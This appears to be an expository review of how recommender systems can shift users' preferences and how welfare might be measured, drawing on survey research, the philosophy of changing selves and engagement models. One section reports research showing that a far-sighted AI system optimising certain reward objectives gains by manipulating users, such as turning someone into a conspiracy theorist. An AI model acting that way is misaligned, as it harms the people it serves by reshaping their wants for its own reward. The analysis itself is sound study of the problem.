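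### Answers that move by themselves

The rival model matters because answers often don't follow preferences closely. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) had users of the film site MovieLens rate films while the site displayed its prediction of each rating. Users rated towards the prediction whether or not it was accurate, although they could tell when a system was manipulating its predictions. They had already seen the films, so some may have used the prediction to fill a gap in their memory.

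In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by showing people something new. In one experiment, about 200 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of five. Before watching, some read that a recommender system had predicted they would give it 4.5, and others read a prediction of 1.5. The experimenters had made up both numbers. People who saw the high number gave the episode 3.48 on average, and people who saw the low one gave it 2.78. When people saw the number only after the episode, the averages were 3.43 and 2.88. A number shown afterwards cannot have changed how much people enjoyed watching the episode, so the effect probably arises while they decide on a rating.

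The number might have changed only people's answers, or it might have changed their evaluation by persuading them that they had enjoyed the episode more than they thought. When the experimenters described the system as an early version still in testing, the gap between the groups shrank to 0.25 points and was no longer significant. People seem to treat a prediction as information rather than simply drifting towards any number on the screen, which makes a real change of opinion harder to rule out. Letting them choose later between this sitcom and another might have shown whether their opinion had changed.

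In another experiment, the system made real predictions, which the researchers shifted up or down. A three-point difference in the shift produced a difference of about half a point in the ratings. Adomavicius and colleagues found that the effect grew steadily with the size of the shift.

A displayed prediction is part of the question's layout, W, but it does not cancel out of comparisons, because the app shows each user a different one. It also feeds back into later predictions. If Dana would have rated a clip 3 but the app displays a prediction of 4.5, she might rate it about 3.25. The company's prediction then looks more accurate than it was, and her inflated rating goes into the data for the next prediction. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) found that graphical displays reduce the effect on ratings, but that none of the designs tested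 removes it.

A person's standards can change too. In 1979 Howard and colleagues studied a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants said in interviews that it had helped, yet they rated themselves as more dogmatic than before. Howard's team suspected that the programme had changed their idea of what counts as dogmatic, and called this *response shift*. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) defines it as occurring whenever a change in the thing measured does not fully explain the change in the answers. In the paper's example, someone rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After an attack of renal colic, they may rate the same back pain only 3, because they can now imagine something worse. Dana could likewise rate pranks lower after seeing an unusually good one, while still ranking them against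 everything else as before.

People may also change how much weight they give to different parts of what they are rating. After a car crash that leaves someone with a lasting disability, friendships may matter more to their quality of life than physical ability. A quality-of-life researcher can treat this shift as a measurement problem, but it may be what someone measuring preferences wants to detect. If Dana rates long evenings lower because she has come to care more about sleep, her preference has changed and her answer should reflect that.

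Economists have worried more about *hypothetical bias*, the gap between what people say they would do or pay and what they actually do or pay. *Anomalies or Expected Behaviors?* (Lades, Zawojska and colleagues, 2022) collects many other oddities in surveys of willingness to pay. People do not always offer much more to improve 1,000 acres of forest than to improve 500. How much they would pay for cleaner air depends on the air quality on the day of the survey. Some agree to a proposal without considering the price, and some give answers that make them look good to others or themselves.

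Lades and colleagues argue that real choices have the same faults as survey answers. They cite an estimate that about 8% of all the credit card interest ever paid in the UK is due to the display of a minimum payment, which draws people towards repaying too little even though they are spending their own money. A researcher who replaces a survey question with a real choice may therefore only exchange one distortion for another.

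### Estimating the noise

Noise is the easiest part of the reporting function to measure, because a researcher can ask the same question twice in one sitting. The preference has little time to change, so any difference between the answers is noise, provided that people do not remember their first answer. MovieLens users who rated a film again were consistent about 60% of the time, according to University of Michigan lecture slides on the study by Cosley and colleagues. They were more consistent when the site showed an accurate prediction, so some of the consistency may come from what is on the screen.

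In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues looked for both noise and lasting change in moral judgements. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, and participants could complete up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered each time so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. These 404 departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

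To look for lasting change, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's decisions in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The 153 least stable participants also seemed to change their priorities a great deal as the study went on. But this measure adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it would grow even if every change were noise.

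Their prediction test is more convincing. A model trained on the first session should make mistakes at a steady rate if someone's answers are noisy but their priorities are fixed, and at a rising rate if their priorities are moving. For the least stable group, mistakes became more frequent after training on three of the four sessions tested. Growing boredom could have the same effect, though, since careless answers are harder to predict.

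Many of the more consistent participants considered fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that developers of an AI system should ignore this change if the participants were getting tired, but follow it if they were working out what they cared about. The researchers conclude that choices alone cannot show which was happening and that people need to be able to give their reasons.

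The company could show that noise does not explain a rise of two hours by asking Omar the same question several times. It still could not tell whether his habit had grown stronger or his preference had changed, because a stronger habit would raise all his answers in the same sitting.

### Using several questions

Asking different questions helps to measure a preference if their errors have separate causes. Suppose two answers are R1 = P + e1 and R2 = P + e2, with errors that are unrelated to each other and to P. The covariance of the answers, a measure of how far they vary together from person to person, then equals the variance of P. But if both answers also contain H, the covariance is the variance of P + H. Among people who all prefer five hours and differ only in habit, the two answers would agree well, but only because both reflect habit. Similarly, a match between Omar's answers and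 his viewing log would give the company only weak evidence that the answers measure his preference, because in the rival model the habit raises both.

Researchers can also check whether questions have kept their meaning. A questionnaire has *measurement invariance* over time if people with the same preference would give the same answers on both occasions, apart from noise. An analyst writes the answer to question j as

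R(j, t) = a(j) + b(j)P(t) + e(j, t)

and tests whether the same values of a and b fit both surveys. Suppose users now give lower ratings to "Pranks are funny" but not to "I look forward to pranks" or "I would miss pranks". The first question has probably changed its meaning for them. The test relies on some of the questions staying the same. It also cannot detect an influence that moves every answer in proportion to b, because a change in the preference would do exactly that. A habit that affects all the answers in this way would pass. Nor does a failed test prove response shift, since Vanier and colleagues note that a new question order, or practice with the questionnaire, can also change the answers.

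Howard's team had a simpler remedy. After the programme, they asked people to rate how dogmatic they had been before it, so that their before and after ratings would use the same standard. This depends on memory, and people often infer what they used to be like from what they are like now and a theory of how much they have changed. Someone who expects a course to improve a skill may remember having been worse at it than they were. Omar might say he always wanted seven hours only because seven now feels normal.

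*Anchoring vignettes* (which are unrelated to the pull of displayed ratings) do not rely on memory in this way. In each survey, Dana rates how much she likes pranks and how much an imaginary person, Sam, likes them. She is told that Sam watches about half the pranks he sees to the end. If both ratings fall from 7 to 5, her scale has probably moved. If only her own rating falls, she probably likes pranks less. This assumes that she applies the same standard to Sam as to herself and pictures him the same way each time. Vignettes can detect response shift, but they would mislead the company about Omar. His habit raises his rating for himself but not his rating for Sam, so it would look like a changed preference.

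### Choosing in a new setting

The original and rival models make different predictions about what Omar would do in a setting where his habit does not carry over. The company could offer him a month of videos on a different device, with no autoplay or notifications, and have him buy a weekly number of hours in advance. He should buy about seven hours if his preference has moved, and about five if only his habit has grown. Spending money gives him a reason to think about what he wants. The price may also lead him to buy fewer hours than he wants, so the company should make the same offer to people who have never had autoplay and compare the averages.

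The test assumes that Omar's habit does not carry over to the new setting. This is plausible if he opens the app because he has sat down on his own sofa. The assumption fails if he decides how many hours to buy by recalling how many he usually watches, since he would then buy seven hours under either model. The test also assumes that the new setting does not change his preference before he chooses, or at least changes it no more than it changes other people's. A hypothetical question about the new device would cost less, but would reintroduce hypothetical bias.

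### Combining what people say with what they do

Stated choices can be useful even when they are wrong. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses them to sort people into types. Someone who gives a 90% chance of taking a job whatever it pays is a different type from someone who says 90% for a high wage and 10% for a low one, even if both exaggerate. Among people who give the same answers, differences in behaviour are better evidence of the effects of circumstances.

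Suppose half of the app's users are keen and half are not, and that 90% of keen users keep autoplay on, compared with 30% of the others. Autoplay raises the chance of watching after midnight from 60% to 70% for keen users and from 20% to 30% for the rest. In the raw data, 60% of people with autoplay watch after midnight and 25% of people without it, a difference of 35 percentage points. Most of this arises because people who keep autoplay on tend to be keen. If earlier survey answers separate the two types, the company can compare like with like and recover the true effect of 10 points. In general, the share of people who would make a choice in circumstances x is

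μ(x) = Σ Pr(answers = p) × Pr(choice | x, answers = p)

where the sum runs over every set of answers p.

Earlier ways of combining stated preferences with observed choices required stronger assumptions. Some limited how much stated and actual preferences could differ, and others attributed the whole gap to poor information. One assumed that a change in circumstances affects what people do only through what they say they want. Méango and colleagues instead assume that the same hidden traits drive both what people say and what they do. The method also requires that the answers reveal those traits, and that the traits account for any link between people's circumstances and their inclination to make the choice. Often the people who answered are not the people whose choices the analyst observes, partly because researchers worry that answering could affect choosing. In that case, the method gives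 a range for the effect instead of a single figure.

One test of the method uses a survey of older Americans. In 2016, people under 65 estimated their chance of working in two years if their health were good and if it were poor. In 2018, the survey recorded their actual health and work. By their predictions, poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates based on what people did were smaller, and correcting them for hidden differences between healthy and unhealthy people with the stated answers made little difference. Hypothetical bias therefore seems to have been a bigger problem here than those hidden differences.

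The method is less useful when preferences change. Méango (2023), in *Using Probabilistic Stated Preference Analyses to Understand Actual Choices*, an earlier version of this work, treats the hidden traits as stable between the survey and the decision. If Omar comes to like the app more after the survey and turns autoplay on for that reason, his earlier answers will not account for that choice. Surveying people after months of autoplay would be no better, because some who were indifferent at first might now answer like keen users. Even if the assumptions hold, the method estimates an effect on behaviour. It can tolerate hypothetical bias because it assumes little about how traits affect answers, but for the same reason we cannot use it to infer a change in preference from a change in answers.

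### When earlier answers determine the next question

Many surveys use earlier answers to choose later questions. If Dana picks a cooking clip over a prank, the next question might put an advert before the cooking clip to see whether she switches. A recommender does something similar when it uses her past choices to decide what to offer her. In both cases, the options she faces depend on her tastes. This can mislead an analyst even if her tastes never change.

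Suppose half of the people surveyed like cooking and pick cooking clips 80% of the time, while the other half pick them 20% of the time. An advert lowers these figures to 60% and 10%. Only people who picked a cooking clip in the first question see the advert, and four in five of them are cooking fans. In the second question, 50% of those who saw the advert pick a cooking clip, compared with 32% of those who didn't. An analyst who looked only at the second question would conclude that the advert makes people more likely to choose cooking clips, although it made both groups less likely to choose them.

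Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, explain when an analyst can avoid this error. The first options must not depend on people's tastes, and the analyst must keep every question in the data. The rule for picking the next question then reveals nothing about a person's tastes beyond what their earlier options and choices show, so the analyst can ignore the rule. If the analyst drops the first questions, the data no longer show why people faced different options later, and the estimates may not approach the true values however many people take part. More answers from each person do reduce the error.

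The same problem arises if a survey starts from behaviour. A company that asks people whether they want more of what they watched last week needs to include last week's choices in the analysis. Train and Wilson found that estimates from surveys built on people's actual choices were consistent only when they properly combined the survey answers with those choices.

Danaf and colleagues assume that each person's tastes stay fixed across all the questions. If picking a cooking clip makes Dana like cooking more, her second answer reflects a different preference than her first, and an analyst who keeps both answers but assumes one fixed preference will still get her preferences wrong.

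## Which preferences count as the user's welfare when they change?

If the company could read Omar's preferences perfectly, it would know that he wanted to watch five hours a week before autoplay, and that he now wants to watch seven but watches eight. He watches three hours too many by his old preference and one too many by his new one. Better measurement would not help the company choose between these figures, because both are already accurate.

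Which preference counts affects what the company should do. Suppose every hour above or below the amount Omar wants is equally bad for him. Cutting his viewing from eight hours to seven would then help him by either preference. Cutting it to five would be ideal by the old preference, but by the new one it would be worse than leaving it at eight, because he would be two hours short instead of one hour over.

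### The earlier preference or the later one

The argument for counting the earlier preference is that the company did not influence it. If the company is judged by what Omar wanted when he installed the app, it has no obvious reason to make him want more. But people also change their minds for good reasons. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but has lost all interest in it and is now committed to physics. On the same day, friends ask her to join a band and a university offers her a place. If only her earlier preference counted, she should join the band.

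The later preference belongs to the person who has to live with the result and usually knows more about it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use something like it to judge nudges, which are changes to a choice setting that steer people without removing options. A nudge passes their test if people would, on reflection afterwards, consider themselves better off. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses an objection from L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself, that a nudge can create the approval that then justifies it. Suppose a government nudges someone who would rather stay childless into adopting. They bond with the child and are glad of the nudge, so it passes the test. But the government pushed them towards something they did not want, knowing that adopting would change what they wanted.

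Sometimes no option passes this test. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, which the novel would have met, and will wish she had written it.

Jon Elster raised a similar problem for utilitarians in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If only satisfied wants matter, nobody harms the fox by keeping the grapes from him, since he does not want them. But he thinks they are sour because he expects not to get any, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster uses the term *adaptive preferences* for preferences that people adjust to what they can get. If the app stopped showing Dana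 documentaries and she lost interest in them, the company would find no loss if it judged by her later preference. Omar's case is slightly different, because autoplay gave him more of something instead of taking something away. But the company would be reasoning in the same circle if it defended autoplay by pointing out that he now wants seven hours.

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. One of her examples is Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti seems to have thought abuse was painful and bad but something women had to put up with. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

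This example counts against accepting whatever a person wants at the time. It does not favour earlier preferences over later ones, since most people would trust Vasanti's later view. It is also unclear whether she ever preferred the abuse. She already thought it was bad, so the change may have been in her beliefs about her rights and her alternatives. Nussbaum proposes judging people's lives partly by a list of central human capabilities, whatever they prefer. Domestic violence is clearly bad by such a list, but the list probably doesn't settle whether Omar should watch videos for five hours a week or seven.

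### Every moment, or a weighted mixture

The company could instead judge each week by what Omar wants that week, on the grounds that he is the one living through it. By this standard, one unwanted hour counts against autoplay every week, but the two hours it added by changing his preference do not. A system can do well on this standard by giving people preferences that are easy to satisfy, as the far-sighted recommender did in the simulations of preference shifts.

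Pettigrew thinks that a person making a decision acts on behalf of all their past, present and future selves, much as the head of a group acts on behalf of its members. The overall value of an outcome o is then a weighted average:

U(o) = Σ α(i)U(i, o)

Here U(i, o) is the value that self i would put on o if it happened, and the weights α(i) add up to one.

Pettigrew illustrates this with numbers. Someone considering adoption values a childless life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. If their present self gets three times the weight of their future self, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. Childlessness scores 12, because its value to them would not change if they did not adopt. In a second case, the person values parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120, but after adopting would value parenthood at only 12 and childlessness at 8. With the same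 weights, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than the 120 for childlessness.

The second case supports the method better. This person prefers parenthood both before and after, so a company or government that looked only at how they rank the options would recommend a life they would value very little.

In the first case, however, parenthood comes out ahead as soon as the future parent's preferences get more than a thirtieth of the weight. A product that gave people intense enough new desires would pass under almost any weighting. Pettigrew concludes that the government may nudge the person in that case to adopt, although he used the same story to show that Thaler and Sunstein's test was too permissive.

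Choosing the weights is another difficulty. Pettigrew argues that people owe at least some weight to each of their selves, unless a self has morally abhorrent values, and may owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for them. Beyond that, they are free to favour the selves they identify with. He acknowledges that many people have never settled on any weights. If the company chose them for Omar, it would have an interest in favouring the Omar who wants seven hours.

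Even agreed weights would not settle how much he should watch. Suppose the old Omar gets three quarters of the weight. If each hour too many or too few is equally bad, the best amount is the five hours the old Omar wanted. If the harm grows with the square of the gap, the best amount is 5.5 hours. The answer can also depend on how the outcomes are described. In an example from Pettigrew's book, adopting a girl called Sophie scores 2 and not adopting her scores 1. When the description also says whether she will be an introvert or an extrovert, adopting scores 0. Pettigrew recommends describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's selves will ever care about, which would be hard for a company to do.

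### Informed preferences and preferences about preferences

Another approach judges preferences by their quality rather than by when the person had them. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) distinguishes three versions of the view that people are well off when they get what they prefer. The *actual* version counts the preferences people happen to have. The *ideal* version counts those they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Fumagalli defends the *informed* version, which counts preferences that people can form from accurate information and careful judgement, and allows some gaps and inconsistencies.

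This would help if Omar's new preference rests on a mistake. Perhaps he watched so much because autoplay kept going, forgot this, and concluded that he must love the app. Reminding him might make him want five hours again. But he could know exactly how autoplay changed him and still want seven hours, just as he knew what he was doing when he wanted five. Both preferences would then be informed.

Critics add that deciding which information and which kinds of reasoning count requires value judgements. Pettigrew gives the example of a nudge to raise someone's monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. Whether a perfectly rational version of the saver would welcome the nudge depends on whether it is irrational to care less about the distant future, and theorists disagree about that. Fumagalli replies that the required amount of information can reasonably vary with the person and the choice.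 That makes the theory more realistic, but it leaves the company to decide what Omar needs to know.

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) would ask Omar which preference he wants to have. His answer would be a *meta-preference*, a preference about which preferences to have. They classify the combinations as follows.

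| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having this preference | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Dislikes having this preference | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Pranks are a guilty pleasure for Dana if she enjoys them but dislikes that she does. Someone who dislikes exercise, and dislikes that about themselves, has a guilty hatred. Ashton and Franklin point out that having a guilty pleasure does not mean wanting to lose it, so they treat preferences about one's future preferences separately. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and would like to start liking them.

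Omar's meta-preferences could determine which of his two preferences counts, without anyone overruling him. If he wants seven hours but wishes he still wanted five, the company has a reason to help him cut down. If he is glad that he has come to enjoy the app more, it has a reason not to. Ashton and Franklin argue that knowing what caused a change is not enough to tell whether it is welcome.

Conflicts of this kind seem to be common. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference?*, cites a survey in which 929 people considered pairs of options, such as a job with more sleep and a job with more pay. For each pair, they said which they would choose and which they would want themselves to choose. The answers differed in 28% of 7,302 cases, all of them hypothetical. Ferreira proposes treating a choice as a sign of welfare only if the person, at the time of the evaluation, would want themselves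 to repeat it.

The main weakness is that meta-preferences can change as well. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But Ashton and Franklin accept that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with what looks like their permission. If months of autoplay have also convinced Omar that seven hours of videos is a good way to spend a week, he will confirm his choice under Ferreira's rule. Asking which meta-preferences he would like to have raises the same problem, because autoplay could have changed that preference too.

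### Objectives for a system that can change its users

An AI developer has to put some standard into the system's objective, whether or not philosophers have agreed on one. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what happens under eight objectives. In their model, the world is in a state s at each step and the person is in a cognitive state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the system takes an action a, the probability of the next pair of states is T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so the action can change the person as well as the world. R_θ(s, a, s′) is how good a person in state θ judges the step to be.

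If one policy is best by every θ the person could reach, the system should follow it. Otherwise, the situation is *normatively ambiguous*. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now wants never to see them, even if he were to become a believer. As a believer, he would always want to see them, even if he were to stop believing, so no single policy is best by both sets of preferences.

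The paper also describes Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. Being a poet would not make him happy, and if his AI assistant encouraged him to become one, he would come to dislike the life.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | The system gains by converting Bob, even if it acts only once |
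| Initial reward | Those the person started with | The system may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | The system cannot help people improve on these, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each step, but the system must leave preferences to develop as they would have without it | Often the system may do nothing |
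| Myopic reward | Those at the current step, with no looking ahead | The system is less capable and may still use clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could reach | Often the system may do nothing |

Under real-time reward, converting Bob increases total reward for the same reason that the feed of football clips did. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 and each later one +100, so total reward is positive by the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for simple cases in which a person can change once and cannot change back. A system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if it can earn a higher average reward afterwards than it ever could without the change.

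Using the initial preferences does not reliably prevent influence either. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will convert him again if he loses interest. The system will push Derek to become a poet because that is what he first wanted, and will keep encouraging him even though he will then score his life at −10 at every step.

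ParetoUD is one of the researchers' own proposals. Under this objective, a policy must be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could reach:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

where π is the policy, π_noop is doing nothing, and EU is the expected total reward. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it cannot improve by one set of preferences without making it worse by another.

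Suppose that Omar's only possible preferences are five and seven hours and that, as before, each hour of difference is equally bad. If doing nothing means that he never gets autoplay and watches five hours, any other amount is worse by his old preference, so the system must leave him at five. If doing nothing means that autoplay stays on and he watches eight hours, the system could choose any amount from six to seven. The range of amounts the system can choose therefore depends heavily on what counts as doing nothing, which the researchers admit is hard to define in practice.

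They conclude that each of the eight objectives either leads to unwanted influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful. Their deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. Better measurement would not solve the problem, because the objectives fail even when the researchers assume that the system knows everyone's preferences and how they change.

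The formal model also cannot show which influences are bad. Suppose Bob is a child who hates piano practice, and the system can give him lessons that would make him love it. The numbers could be the same as for the conspiracy theories, yet most people would approve of the lessons. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their example and say the right objective may be impossible to identify from the mathematics alone. They remain fairly hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change even though they have no theory of which preferences count.

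### Preferences as evidence of welfare

All of these standards except Nussbaum's assume that welfare consists in satisfying preferences of some kind. Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson reject this. In a passage that Fumagalli quotes, they say that preferences are reliable indicators of what is good for people if people seek to benefit themselves and are good judges of what benefits them. On this view, Omar's two preferences are evidence about his welfare, and the company has to decide how far to trust each one, not which one defines his welfare.

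Whether to trust a user's preference depends partly on how the user came to have it. Suppose an app is good for half of its users and bad for the other half. If 80% of the users it is good for and 20% of the others come to want more of it, a user who wants more has an 80% chance of benefiting from it. If autoplay raises these figures to 90% and 80%, that chance falls to 53%, so wanting more of the app is almost no evidence that it is good for the user.

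When behaviour changes a preference, the preference becomes weaker evidence of what is good for the person if the change would have happened whether or not the activity was good for them. Self-herding, as described by Ariely and Norton, and mere exposure probably change preferences in this way. Change through learning can strengthen the evidence, though someone who has learned that they enjoy olives may be no better at judging how olives affect their health.

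*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) applies the evidential view to policies large enough to change what whole populations want. For smaller interventions, it considers trusting whichever preference fits better with the person's other attitudes. If Omar still cares about sleep and regrets his late nights, this test would favour five hours. The test fails if the policy has also changed those other attitudes. The article suggests using preferences only to set a range, and combining them with other evidence about welfare. For Omar, the range might be five to seven hours. Eight would then be too many, but the company would need other evidence to choose a number within the range.

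The evidential view also suggests a more modest defence of recommender systems than the usual one. Standard evaluations treat clicks and similar behaviour as the ground truth about users' satisfaction, according to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026). The justification for this practice is that recommenders estimate people's preferences and so find items that are good for them. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that this justification fails because the research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and relies instead on old economic theories that behavioural scientists and philosophers have since undermined. They therefore doubt that recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

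This does not mean that recommenders make people worse off. A company could still have good evidence that its recommendations help people, but it would need evidence other than users choosing what it recommended. Those choices are particularly weak evidence if the recommender helped produce the preferences it satisfies.

### Welcome changes

A rule that treated every change in preference as harm would also condemn changes that are good for people. Someone recovering from addiction may come to prefer a quiet evening to a drug they once valued above everything else. Students learn to enjoy books that used to bore them. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness in everything but would like to value it slightly less. He expects to pick up some of his friend Gail's more frivolous outlook if he spends more time with her.

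Meta-preferences work well for Giang, and for people with an addiction who wish they did not want the drug. They work less well for education, because a child who hates practising the piano may have no wish to love it. The child's later approval is not enough on its own, since Bob would also approve of having become a conspiracy theorist. But Bob's new preference depends on false beliefs, and he would probably lose it if he had accurate information, whereas the young pianist would keep theirs.

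How a preference changed matters, as well as what it became. Rosa and Karim both now want to watch seven hours of videos a week, and both do. Rosa turned autoplay off, tried many kinds of clip and found several that she loves. Karim's preference grew gradually while autoplay ran. If welfare is simply the satisfaction of present preferences, they are equally well off. On the evidential view, Rosa's preference is better evidence that the app is good for her than Karim's is that it is good for him. Karim may also have a complaint that does not depend on his welfare, because the company changed what he wanted without asking him.

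How much this matters varies from person to person. Pettigrew notes that some people would rather make their own mistakes than do better because of a nudge. He therefore thinks the test should be whether people are glad of the nudge as well as the choice. Ashton and Franklin say people have preferences about what changes their preferences, and generally like changing through self-development. They propose that a recommender ask permission before showing something likely to change a user, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. But they also say people can welcome a change that a recommender caused, so Karim might not mind.

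Asking permission works only if the company can predict the change and the user can understand it. A warning that "people who turn on autoplay usually end up wanting to watch two more hours a week" would be clear. Describing to a child what it will be like to love music is much harder, so parents and teachers often have to decide without the child's informed consent. A company offering videos to adults can rarely give this reason for not asking permission.

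## How can user welfare be measured when use changes what users want?

A company that has chosen a standard of welfare still needs evidence about how its users are doing. Companies and researchers mostly use six kinds of measure, and each captures a different part of the causal model.

| Measure | What it captures | How feedback distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Behaviour | It rises with preference, habit and autoplay alike, whether or not the user is better off |
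| Immediate rating, such as a thumbs-up | Stated preference about one item | The user judges by present tastes, which earlier items may have changed |
| "Was this worth your time?" | Stated preference about a whole session | People who have come to want long sessions approve of long sessions |
| Delayed regret question | Later stated preference about earlier behaviour | Regret fades if the user's standards have moved along with the behaviour |
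| Payment required to stop | Preference between the app and money | The sum rises as the preference or the habit grows |
| Outcomes such as mood or sleep | An effect of behaviour | A changed preference does not alter recorded sleep, though it may alter how people report their mood |

Omar's case shows how far these can diverge. Suppose that when he wants P hours a week, viewing is worth P − h dollars an hour to him after he has watched h hours that week. Watching B hours in a week is then worth PB − B²/2 dollars. Before autoplay he wants five hours and watches five, which is worth $12.50. Once autoplay has had its full effect, he wants seven and watches eight, and would ask for $24 to give up a week on the app. The payment measure has nearly doubled, although by his old preference those eight hours are worth only $8. Asking him about unwanted time wouldn't reveal the change either. He will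 report one unwanted hour both in the first week of autoplay and a year later, although by his old preference the number has grown from one to three.

### When more use goes with less welfare

Time spent can mislead a company even if nobody's preferences change. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a user with two conflicting parts. In their model, one part is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. The other looks ahead, and its preferences count as the user's own.

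After each clip, the impulsive part carries on automatically with probability p, which they call "moreishness". Otherwise the forward-looking part decides. It gets an average value v from each clip until it has had enough, and after each clip there is a probability q that it still wants another. Each clip also costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. If she opens the app at all, then on average

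clips watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the clips she wanted, and the second covers those she watched after she stopped wanting more. Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8 for Dana.

| Moreishness (p) | Clips wanted | Unwanted clips | Clips watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
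| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave Dana worse off, so she stops opening the app. If a company made its clips steadily more moreish, her viewing would nearly triple and then drop to nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is why some of the heaviest users quit "cold turkey". The company could also have reached nine clips a session by making the clips better. With p = 0 and q = 8/9, the average session is the same length, but Dana wants all nine clips and the net value is 18 instead of 6.

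They suggest using surveys to tell the two apart, for instance by checking whether people are more satisfied after longer sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the clips are probably both valuable and moreish. But this check can miss a serious problem. When p and q are both 0.8, the model implies that Dana's net value from a session of t clips is 0.5t + 1.5 on average, so longer sessions always look better. This is because many of the longer sessions are ones in which she wanted more clips. Removing the moreishness would still raise her average net value from 6 to 10. The company would learn more by changing p for a random group of users and then asking about satisfaction.

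The company could also ask people how much of their viewing they had wanted. In the model, the unwanted part is p/(1 − p), so the company can calculate p directly from the answers. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising unwanted viewing, because it is zero for anyone who never opens the app.

In the model, Dana's forward-looking preferences are fixed. Suppose that months of use raise q from 0.8 to 0.9 while p stays at 0.8. She now wants ten clips and watches fourteen, so she still reports four unwanted clips. The net value has risen from 6 to 16 when measured by her present preference, but has fallen from 6 to 1 when measured by her earlier one.

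### Inferring value from one strong signal

Surveys reach few users, so companies want to infer value from the behaviour they already record. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat value as a latent yes-or-no variable V and estimate the probability that a user values an item, given everything the user did with it. A company can rank items by this probability instead of choosing its own weights for clicks, replies and other actions.

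The method needs an *anchor*, a signal whose relation to value the designer already knows. For notifications on Twitter, the anchor was the "See less often" button, on the assumption that nobody presses it on something they value. An anchor must meet three conditions. It must carry information about value whatever else the user did. It must not cause any of the other behaviours in the model. And once a user has given the signal, what it indicates about value must not depend on the behaviours that led to it, so a press after opening a tweet must indicate dislike as reliably as a press without opening it.

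Suppose, for simplicity, that users press the button on 10% of the clips they do not value and never on clips they do value. If they watched 200 clips to the end and pressed the button on four of them, they did not value about 40 of the 200. A clip watched to the end therefore has about an 80% chance of being valued.

Milli and colleagues fitted their model to three days of Twitter data. They set the initial probability that a user values a tweet at 0.5. A click raised it to 0.65 and a reply to 0.93. In an earlier version of the model, the probability after a click was 0.32, as if clicking were a sign of dislike. That version didn't account for the fact that people often open a tweet to find out what it is before they ask to see less of it.

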